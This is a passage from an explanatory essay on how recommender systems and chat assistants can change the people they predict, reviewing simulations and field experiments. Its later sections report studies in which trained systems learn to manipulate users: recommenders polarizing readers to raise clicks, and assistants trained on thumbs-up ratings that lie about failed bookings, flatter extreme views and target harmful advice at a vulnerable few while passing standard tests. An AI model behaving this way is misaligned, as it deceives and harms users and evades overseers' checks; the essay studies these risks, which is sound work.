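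When the simulated service trained its model only once, users became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When it retrained at every step, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than their tastes warranted. This excess similarity grew with each cycle and did not increase utility. Users who got less out of the service tended to resemble their nearest neighbors more.

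This is a menu effect, which arises because position influences choices but the system is trained on those choices as if they reflected only taste. Chaney and colleagues therefore tried reweighting the data to correct for the influence of past recommendations. In a preliminary test, this raised utility and reduced the excess similarity. They noted that recommenders may not change underlying preferences, especially over short periods. *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for such simulations, later rebuilt their set-up, including the comparison between single and repeated training.

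*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users whose tastes change in response to recommendations. A user's interest in an item typically rises when she clicks on it and falls when she sees it and doesn't click. For example, if her interest in folk is 1, the logistic curve gives a 73 percent chance that she clicks on a folk track. If each click raises her interest by 0.01 and each refusal lowers it by 0.01, every folk track she sees raises it by 0.0046 on average. If her interest were −1, every track would lower it by 0.0046 on average. At 0 the average change is zero, but a short run of clicks or refusals is enough to move her interest away from 0, and it then tends to keep moving in the same direction.

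Jiang and colleagues prove that under broad conditions like these, a user's interest in an item that keeps appearing ends up arbitrarily far from where it began, which they call degeneracy. A perfectly accurate recommender tends to produce degeneracy fastest, because it keeps showing the items the user is most likely to click. Random recommendations also produce it, but slowly. Adding some randomness to a good recommender can even speed it up by uncovering the items that attract the user most. Protecting against degeneracy requires a steady supply of new items, so that the service can limit how often it shows any one of them.

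All of this follows from the assumption that clicking on an item increases a user's interest in it. If the fortieth play of a song made her like it less, her interest could level off. In this model, the recommender affects how fast tastes grow more extreme, but whether they do depends on the user.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that Jiang's items were independent of one another, so that a reaction to one jazz record revealed nothing about the next. They used the more realistic method of matching lists of numbers, described earlier, which gives each item a score, s. The system converts the score into a predicted probability p that she will like the item. For a positive score, the true probability is

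p + k·(1 − p)·r(s), with r(s) = 2.33·s·e^(−s²)

where k, between 0 and 1, expresses how easily recommendations sway her. With a k of 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62 percent chance that she will like a record, and the truth is 79 percent. The system learns from her reactions and raises the score. At a score of 1 it predicts 73 percent and the truth is 85. At a score of 2 it predicts 88 percent and the truth is 89. For negative scores, she likes the item a little less than the system predicts.

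Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, in their model, learning never stops because the user is always slightly more extreme than the latest prediction. The only equilibrium is a user with no preferences at all, and the slightest preference moves her away from it. These results follow largely from the assumption that the user's taste is an exaggeration of whatever the system predicts. Kalimeris and colleagues also point out that many real recommenders do not meet the conditions under which Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining converges.

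Farina and Perdomo's more recent stability guarantee holds however people respond, but it concerns how well the models fit the data and doesn't limit how much a listener's taste changes. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that even recommenders that don't plan ahead can shift preferences in undesirable ways.

### Showing people less of what they click

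Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected people if more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For three weeks, the researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these people and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. The difference in exposure between the groups grew over time, and the people who saw fewer of these videos liked, commented on and otherwise interacted with content up to 2 percent more.

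So the original ranking wasn't maximizing these users' engagement, let alone giving them what they wanted. The result fits the example of the party host who keeps refilling the bowl of chips. It doesn't confirm preference amplification, because the researchers didn't measure users' tastes before or after. The users may never have wanted so many of these videos, in which case the recommender had estimated their tastes wrongly but not changed them.

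### Bots that obey and people who don't

Much of the alarm about video recommendations came from audits in which automated accounts accept whatever the service suggests. These accounts reach increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as links on other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, uses simulations to offer an explanation. Most users get little out of extreme content and rarely choose it when they have alternatives, and the recommender may then learn to show less of it. Feedback between users' choices and recommendations can therefore nearly remove content that users mildly dislike, just as it can fill a list with content they mildly prefer.

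*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) used automated accounts, or bots, that began with the browsing histories of real people. It concluded that individual preferences matter more than recommendations and that popular claims of widespread manipulation are overstated. When a bot with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon became more moderate too. The study doesn't cover the years before 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm and said that this had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 percent. Experiments of this type also can't detect a shift in preferences, because bots have no opinions to change.

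Liu, Hu and colleagues therefore studied people in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in the United States. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four. A balanced menu had two videos from each side of the debate. A slanted menu had three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered questions about their opinions a week before the session and immediately after it.

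If people picked at random, the share of videos they watched from the opening video's side would be about 12 percentage points higher with slanted menus than with balanced ones. The difference would be 25 points if a single pick from the other side did not reverse the slant of the next menu. Among participants with firm views, who always started with a video from their own side, the slanted menus shifted liberals' choices by 6 points and conservatives' by 12. Both groups also chose their own side 4 to 5 points more often than random picking would explain, so their existing preferences affected what they watched as well as the menus.

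Their opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, nearly all the effects of slanted menus were indistinguishable from zero, in experiments that could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. Both exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage studies, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The researchers found only minimal changes in attitude across all four experiments, including the fourth, in which they chose the videos themselves and made some sequences increasingly extreme. Watching 23 minutes of video can still affect opinions, because the first video moderates saw did change theirs, by two or three times the smallest menu effect the experiments could detect.

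### Changing real feeds

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report an experiment run on Facebook itself during the 2020 American election. The 23,377 participants included a treatment group, for whom Facebook ranked all posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower for three months. Researchers from Meta, Facebook's owner, worked on the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and text.

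Like-minded sources supplied 53.7 percent of what the control group saw and 36.2 percent of what the treatment group saw, or 143 and 92 posts on a typical day. Sources from the other side made up only part of the difference, supplying 20.7 percent in the control group and 27.9 percent in the treatment group. The treatment had no detectable effect on any of the eight main measures of attitude, which included hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

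People in the treatment group interacted with like-minded posts less in total because they saw fewer of them. But they were more likely to interact with each one they did see, by 0.04 standard deviations for clicks and likes and 0.13 for comments and shares. Nyhan and colleagues interpret this as a persistent inclination to seek out congenial material, which would mean that the treatment changed what people saw but not what they preferred. Another explanation is that ranking posts lower removes the least appealing ones first, so those that remained were the ones people would have reacted to anyway.

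A similar experiment on X found an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users (4,965, according to Nature Asia) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

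According to *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved users' political opinions to the right, while switching it off changed little. Users for whom it was switched on became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable.

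The researchers traced this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional news media. People who saw its feed began to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm stopped choosing their posts. This resembles the jazz channel from the second week. These lasting follows may explain why experiments that switch an algorithm off, such as earlier ones on Meta's platforms, find no effect. The result doesn't establish that the algorithm gave people lasting new preferences, because those who kept their new opinions may also have kept seeing the posts that had prompted them.

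Party identification didn't detectably change. In its summary of the study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that deeper identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

### Could a few weeks reveal a slow change?

These experiments could have detected a gradual change only if it was fast enough. If attitudes drift steadily, an effect just under Nyhan and colleagues' limit of 0.12 standard deviations in three months would grow to nearly half a standard deviation in a year, which would be large. Their study was more sensitive to changes in hostility between supporters of the two parties. It could detect an effect of 0.019 standard deviations, or less than 0.08 a year at a steady rate, and found none. A change of this size in like-minded posts is therefore unlikely to cause a rapid drift in that hostility.

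But the drift might not be steady, and it might already have happened. Participants had used Facebook before the experiment, many of them for years, and removing an influence doesn't necessarily undo its effects. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between newer and long-time users, which is some evidence against this, but they still call for longer experiments and for studies of new users. For ethical reasons, they reduced congenial content rather than increasing it, and an increase might have had a larger effect.

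Liu and colleagues defend their 23-minute exposure by comparing it with other persuasion experiments, where the median exposure in their review was 101 seconds. This is a good answer to anyone who expects videos to persuade people immediately, but it doesn't address the concern that a taste builds up over years of viewing, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Even a long experiment would miss some slow effects if it randomized only individuals. If ranking by engagement leads everyone on a platform to write angrier posts, both groups in the experiment will see those posts, and comparing the groups will show no difference. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of their ranking algorithms on partisan hostility. In its own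 experiment, people felt worse about their political opponents immediately after reading posts from an engagement-based timeline than after reading chronological ones, but it is unclear whether such feelings last. Chaney and colleagues raise the same issue for entertainment, because Amazon and Netflix use viewing data to decide what to produce.

Political opinions may also be a poor guide to tastes in general. People hear about gun control from friends, television and campaigns, and many have held a view on it for years. No campaigns try to change a listener's preference for quiet jazz, and she may hear most of her music through the music service. The null results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that feeds quickly radicalize most of their users, but only weak evidence against the claim that recommenders shape tastes in music or clothes. A direct test would give new subscribers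 different recommendations for a year, then offer them all the same balanced selection on an unfamiliar service and record what they chose.

### The prediction and the assumption behind it

These changes in behavior could have made the recommender's estimates more accurate, made its assumption that choices reveal stable preferences more accurate, or done neither. A relevant study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that X's feed amplifies content at odds with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. Democrats often reply to such posts to argue, and the algorithm apparently learns from the replies to show them more of these posts. This mechanism fits the data but still needs a causal test.

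| Finding | Did the estimate come true? | Did choices reveal stable preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with fixed tastes (Chaney and colleagues) | Partly, because users favored whatever ranked highly | Preferences were stable, but choices also reflected the ranking |
| Interest that feeds on clicks (Jiang and colleagues) | Yes, if the system predicts that the user will like what it keeps showing her | No, because interest kept moving |
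| Fewer borderline videos (Kalimeris and colleagues) | Not measured | Doubtful, since people interacted more when they saw less of what they had been clicking |
| Slanted video menus (Liu and colleagues) | Not tested, because chance decided who got which menu | Opinions were mostly stable, but choices partly reflected the menu |
| Fewer like-minded posts (Nyhan and colleagues) | Not tested | Attitudes were stable, and a taste for like-minded posts seems to have been too |
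| X's algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | Engagement rose, but accuracy for individuals is unknown | Opinions on issues moved, while partisanship didn't |
| Arguing in replies on X | Apparently, since people replied as predicted | No, if they replied to posts they disliked |

The field experiments are solid evidence of effective performativity, since changing what people were shown reliably changed what they did. Barnesian performativity in the estimates is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies checked whether people's behavior matched a fixed prediction more closely with the recommender than without it.

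The case of the angry replies would be Barnesian only in the system's prediction. The system predicts that a Democrat will reply to a post and shows it to her, and she replies. The prediction is correct, but the reason for showing her the post is wrong because she doesn't want to see it.

The most suggestive result comes from a simulation by Kalimeris and colleagues, in which a recommender wrongly assumes that a user's tastes are stable and that her clicks reveal them almost perfectly. At first, each recommendation changes her tastes a little. But as the scores grow, the chance that she likes any given item approaches either 0 or 100 percent, and each new recommendation changes her tastes less. Eventually her tastes become firm and her clicks reveal them almost perfectly, so the recommender's assumptions become approximately true.

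## Systems that score better by changing the user

In the simulation by Kalimeris and colleagues, the recommender changed people's tastes only as a side effect of recommending items to match them. A system can also score better because of the change itself. Suppose a music company judges its software by how many songs each listener plays to the end. The software can raise that number by finding songs a listener likes better, or by making her easier to please, for example by getting her used to a style of jazz that fills half the catalog. The number doesn't distinguish between the two, so training favors whichever raises it.

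A performatively optimal model would improve its score both by predicting people's behavior more accurately and by changing that behavior, but ordinary retraining does not account for the benefit of changing people. It therefore matters which training methods exploit that benefit without being designed to.

The changes in users that improve a system's score also depend on what the score measures. If a company scores its software on accuracy, the score improves when people become more predictable and so match the software's estimates more closely. An engagement score improves with any change that produces more clicks, even one that makes the software's current estimates wrong.

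### An incentive that training can hide

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm's own behavior causes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They are concerned about software that uses such a shift to improve its score when its developers only wanted better predictions. They don't regard the shifts as bad in themselves. For example, a collision alarm should make drivers brake and so prevent the crashes it predicts.

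An incentive can exist without affecting anything. A model would score better on its final test if it memorized the answers, but developers keep those answers out of training. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a training method doesn't act on it and revealed when it does. They built two simple problems to test which methods keep incentives hidden.

In one example, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The intended solution is to guess zero for both. But whenever the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other is exactly zero in the next round. If both normally have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 raises the expected penalty by about 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. Ordinary training doesn't find this strategy because it adjusts each guess using only the current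 round's error.

The researchers then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. A copy that happens to guess high in one round has an easier problem in the next, so it scores well and the method duplicates it. With large populations, the programs often learned to guess high, although the penalty had not changed.

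The other problem is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current round's score and takes a full point from the next. A program that maximizes only its current score should always defect, but population-based training often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also produced cooperation in three of five runs, without any population. The program usually repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves mostly followed cooperation and earned 0, while its defections mostly followed defection and earned −0.5. Cooperation could therefore look as good as defection to a method that used only immediate rewards. Cooperation is harmless here, but a supposedly short-sighted recommender could learn in the same way to give up immediate reward for later gains from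 changing its users.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Readers became more interested in whatever topic the service put at the top, and they used the service more if they liked what they saw there. Population-based training that selected for accuracy made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, only one type of reader was usually left. A service can thus become more accurate by driving away people who are hard to predict, which changes its records without changing anyone's mind. The simulation guaranteed some shift, so it is evidence only that the training method can increase that shift. The increase occurred only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. In less accurate ones, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

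As a remedy, the researchers tried moving each copy of the program between separate groups of users, so that no copy would stay with a group long enough to benefit from having changed it. This largely worked in the two simple problems but not in the news service.

### A recommender that plans ahead

Some recommenders use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a long series of recommendations. Their developers want them to consider later clicks, so the incentive to change users is no longer hidden. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw a causal diagram in which a recommendation can affect later clicks both directly and through the user's opinions, and the software observes only the clicks. They say that a recommender exploits user tampering if it ever makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced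 if recommendations didn't change preferences. This definition doesn't require any person or software to have intended the change.

One test of the idea used five simulated readers of political news. A strongly left-wing reader starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Whenever the service shows her something from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75 percent.

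A Q-learning program made 30 recommendations to each reader. It learned to start with centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of reader each one was. It then showed left-wing readers mainly right-wing articles for about a quarter of the session, although these readers seldom clicked on them. After that, it returned to left-wing articles. The program polarized every reader except the centrist.

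With a 40 percent chance of a click on each, 30 left-wing articles would bring an average of 12 clicks. Suppose that showing her eight right-wing articles first is enough to raise her chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 75 percent. Those eight would bring about one click and the remaining 22, all left-wing, would bring 16.5, for a total of more than 17.

This particular plan would probably fail on most real people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarization rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own. But in the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, people who saw a larger share of posts from the other side for three months became no more hostile to it. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose a version of Q-learning that provably approaches the best available plan, a guarantee industrial systems lack. The simulation therefore supports the claim that if some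 way of changing people would raise a system's score, a standard method can find it without any instruction to manipulate them.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward function with one for each "cognitive state" the user might be in. In this model, called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the system's actions can move the user from one cognitive state to another. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so a change of reward in the model isn't always a preference shift.

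In their main example, a system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy videos. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone turns him back. His two selves score the system's actions as follows:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts three times. If it always leaves Bob alone, he scores it 10 each time, totaling 30. If it always shows him the videos, he scores the first showing −100 and, once converted, the next two 100 each, totaling 100. A system that maximizes the sum of the user's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward, and they think it is the closest match to recommenders that maximize clicks over a long period.

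Other standard objectives use the same table differently. Under final reward, everything is scored by Bob's preferences at the end, so converting him scores 300 and leaving him alone scores 30. Conversion scores higher even if the system acts only once. The researchers compare this to RLHF, where a rater judges an answer after reading it and may have been swayed by it. Initial reward uses Bob's preferences at the start, and the system leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it keeps him one and would convert him again if he changed his mind. Myopic reward counts only the next reaction, and the system again leaves Bob alone unless he is already a conspiracy theorist.

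A large initial penalty doesn't remove the incentive under real-time reward. If Bob hated the first video ten times as much, scoring it −1,000, converting him would still give a higher total reward once the system acted at least 13 times. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a class of problems in which the user can change only once. In these problems, a system with a long enough horizon will change the user if the changed user gives a higher average reward in the long run.

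Shortening the horizon removes some incentives but strengthens others. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that optimizes over a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

A defender of real-time reward might object that the example's scores were chosen to produce the problem. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his present self should score the first video low enough to outweigh any later enjoyment. The researchers reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to protect what he wants, and the two selves could keep escalating without limit. This reply is fairly convincing, because adding the scores already assumes that both selves use the same scale, and no measurement of either Bob can establish that.

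### Chat assistants trained on thumbs up

Chat assistants have usually been trained on ratings from paid raters, but companies can get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant on ratings of this kind. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that behaved well in almost all of their test conversations. Language models played the users, and in most settings the researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for this role too. Over several rounds, they collected ratings of the latest version of the assistant and trained it to produce more of the kinds of responses that had received a thumbs up.

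| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned to do | Did it need to change the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage the wish | No |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip | Yes, what the user believed or planned |
| Advice about a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers, so that more users took the risk | Yes, what the user decided |
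| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views | No |

The advice setting is the closest to Bob's case, because the assistant's later ratings depended on what the user had decided to do. But the researchers designed the setting so that users who took the risk enjoyed it, and they describe this setup as unrealistic. In the therapy and political settings, the assistant catered to wishes and opinions users already had. These results are evidence that training on approval can produce harmful advice, but not that it leads an assistant to change what people want.

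In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 percent of users reward harmful answers. The assistant learned to recognize these users from information about their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sound advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed it.

Two remedies had mixed results. Even when ordinary safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, though they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which the filter often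 missed.

When asked to reason privately before answering, a trained model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. This may not be how it arrived at the advice, since a model's written reasoning can differ from what determines its answer.

Williams and colleagues trained these assistants on conversations of only one or two turns. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, they found no significant increase in harmful behavior, which they attribute to unstable training. Their experiments therefore show assistants winning approval quickly, not gradually changing a user for later reward, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

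### Evidence from deployed systems

All these results come from simulations in which the researchers decided how users would react and made some harmful actions raise the system's score. They show that common training methods can exploit such opportunities, but not how often those opportunities arise with real people.

There is some evidence from people. A user study by Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that RLHF can make a language model better at convincing human evaluators that its wrong answers are right. Carroll and colleagues point to flattery by chat assistants and clickbait in recommenders as documented behaviors that fit the incentives they describe. But systems can also learn these behaviors by exploiting preferences people already have. For example, a misleading headline can get someone to click without changing what she wants.

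The experiment on X's feed comes closer, because the algorithm both increased engagement and changed people's opinions. But the researchers didn't establish that the reason it promoted conservative content was that users would engage more once their opinions changed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice.

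A company could test whether rewarding a recommender for long-term engagement leads it to change users' tastes. It would train two recommenders on the same records, rewarding one only for immediate clicks and the other for clicks over the following months. It would assign users to them at random and later offer everyone the same choices to compare their tastes. If the second recommender changed tastes more, and in directions that increased later engagement, the difference in rewards would be the most likely explanation.

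### Measuring a change against a safe one

The 2022 paper also proposes that companies estimate a recommender's effect on preferences before releasing it. A company would train a model on records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what those people chose, using the logit choice model to infer preferences from the choices. The company could then simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under the new recommender.

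To judge the predicted change, the researchers don't define a good shift. They name some "safe shifts" and penalize departures from them. One safe course is for preferences to stay as they were. The other is for them to develop as they would under a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The researchers then score the items a user chose under the new system by the preferences she would have had on each safe course. The scores below are totals for simulated users:

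| Recommender | Scored by preferences at the time | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best when judged by the preferences its users ended up with, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The researchers had designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes chose less randomly, with a higher β in the logit model, and were therefore easier to engage. This rewarded the recommender for shifting users towards those tastes. A recommender that does this to people also makes them behave more like a reliable chooser in the logit model, which would be Barnesian performativity in the model's form.

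The penalty largely prevented the shift. Engagement was 30 percent lower than with the unpenalized long-term recommender, a loss that the researchers describe as slight but that a company would notice.

These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company couldn't see. When the researchers estimated the scores with their trained model instead, the penalized recommender still ranked above the unpenalized one. But the model underestimated the harm done by the unpenalized recommender, the one that most needed checking. It estimated that recommender's score by initial preferences at 1.28, when the true score was −0.08.

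Random recommendations are also a strange standard for how a person should develop, since they influence people too. A listener who discovers a lifelong love of jazz through a good recommendation has departed from what the method treats as safe. The researchers accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalize some harmless changes.

### Eight standards for acceptable influence

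Suppose a woman with health problems tells her assistant to refuse any future request for fast food. Months later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. If the assistant has spent those months soothing her worries about her health, it has partly caused her new request. Whether it should order the burger depends on which of her preferences should take priority, and Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to that question in 2024.

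They tested them on Bob and several other imaginary people. Derek, whom they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but won't become one unless his assistant encourages him, and he would hate being one. Another, a person who reads the news, enjoys clickbait at first but then loses trust in the service.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Converts Bob? | Makes Derek a poet? | Serves clickbait? |
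|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Yes | No | Only at the last step |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Yes | Yes | No |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as she would have become without the system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, but the system may not alter how she develops | No | No | No |
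| Myopic reward | The user now, ignoring the future | No | Yes | Yes |
| Privileged reward | Whichever self the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | No | No | No |

A system that maximizes final reward encourages Derek to write poetry until the last step and then stops, so that he still wants to be a poet when his preferences are used to judge the outcome. Systems that maximize initial reward or natural shifts reward push him into poetry because the preferences they use favor it, and they give no weight to his misery afterwards.

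Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid all three mistakes by doing nothing to influence the user. But people use tutors and therapists because they want to change, and a rule against altering how someone develops would forbid much of what an AI tutor is meant to do.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is lying on the couch scrolling through bad news. While tired, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Her scores are identical to Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy videos. Any rule based only on the scores must either convert Bob and nudge Diana or leave both alone. Leaving Bob alone while nudging Diana therefore requires information that the scores don't contain. One could reply that Diana should be left alone too, but it would be a strange coincidence if that were right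 for everyone with the same scores.

Even ParetoUD, which requires every self to agree, can leave someone less happy. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. Each of Charlie's possible selves scores this at least as high as inaction, so ParetoUD recommends it. The original Charlie was mildly dissatisfied and scored his days −1, while the frightened Charlie drinks more but is harder to satisfy and scores his days −5.

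Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct objective for people who change. They remain cautiously hopeful because people often do an acceptable job of helping friends through changes without a theory of how to do it.

### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose governing the way preferences change instead of choosing one self to obey. They start from three claims about preferences. Preferences have layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to lasting values. They change over time, and people construct them partly through interaction, including interaction with the systems that measure them. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and they regard influence as unavoidable. In their proposal, a system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

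- Inner coherence: it may not set a person's wants, goals and values too much against one another.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she should not strongly prefer some other course that was readily available.
- Bounded influence: it may move her preferences only so far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it may not worsen the factual errors on which her preferences rest.
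- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bob and Diana have identical scores, which leave out a difference that epistemic integrity can capture, because conspiracy videos would lead Bob to believe falsehoods and exercise wouldn't do that to Diana. Reflective endorsement alone wouldn't protect Bob, since he would approve of the change once converted.

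The limits remain a sketch, and Kanwal and Tran report no experiments. Their formula for bounded influence measures the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ with the system], E[θₜ under the baseline])

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, E is the average over possible outcomes, and d is a measure of distance. The total of Δ over time must stay within a budget, and no single value may exceed a cap. The formula averages before it compares, so it can miss large effects. If preferences are positions on a political scale, a system equally likely to push a centrist far left or far right would leave her expected position in the center, and Δ would be zero. Performative power avoids this problem because it averages the size of each person's change.

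The choice of baseline is as open to dispute here as it was for safe shifts. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They also want stricter requirements for systems with more influence.

Most of these limits barely apply to the listener whose service has doubled the amount of jazz she plays. She believes nothing false about jazz, it conflicts with none of her values, and she is glad to have found it. Whether the service went too far depends almost entirely on the baseline and the budget. Kanwal and Tran leave both open, and a company that set its own budget would have a commercial reason to make it large.

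## How people respond when they know they are being predicted

The music service could double the amount of jazz its listener plays without her knowing that it had a model of her, but many people do know that software is predicting them, and this knowledge can itself change what they do. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking described a process of this kind, the looping effect, in which people change because experts have classified them, and the experts then have to revise the classification. One of his cases was multiple personality. Patients diagnosed with it in the 1970s and 1980s learned how people with the condition were supposed to behave, and came to show more personalities than earlier patients had. Psychiatrists then changed their description of the condition to match. Hacking contrasted people with quarks, which don't change in response to how physicists classify them.

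A recommender that retrains every night revises its classifications without experts. Researchers have found evidence that its users respond both by behaving more as it predicts and by working around its predictions.

### Ratings that follow the display

Many services display a predicted rating next to a film or a song, say 4.5 stars. In the three laboratory experiments of *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius of the University of Minnesota and colleagues found that this number affected how people rated the item themselves. People who had just watched a television program gave it a rating closer to the one displayed. The effect was linear, so doubling the error in the displayed rating moved people's own ratings about twice as far. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they treated the number as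 information rather than just echoing it.

Suppose a viewer would give a program 3 stars if she saw no prediction, and that her rating moves 30 percent of the way towards whatever the service displays. If the service displays 4.5, she gives the program 3.45. The service's error is now 1.05 stars instead of 1.5, although its prediction is the same. If it then displays her latest rating as its prediction for a similar program, she gives that one about 3.14, and the next about 3.04. Retraining therefore brings the prediction down to 3, whereas in the jazz example it settled at twice what people would have played without the service. This happens only if her own opinion stays at 3. If seeing 4.5 stars makes her like this sort of program more, the prediction will settle above 3.

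A star rating can't distinguish between these cases, since she may be copying the number. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* reports three experiments in which people instead said how much they would pay for digital songs. Randomly assigned recommendations shifted these amounts, and so did real recommendations with errors added. This happened even when everyone had to listen to a sample of the song first. Copying can't easily explain the shift, because the recommendations weren't prices. But people made these judgments on the spot, so the experiments don't show that anyone's taste in music changed lastingly.

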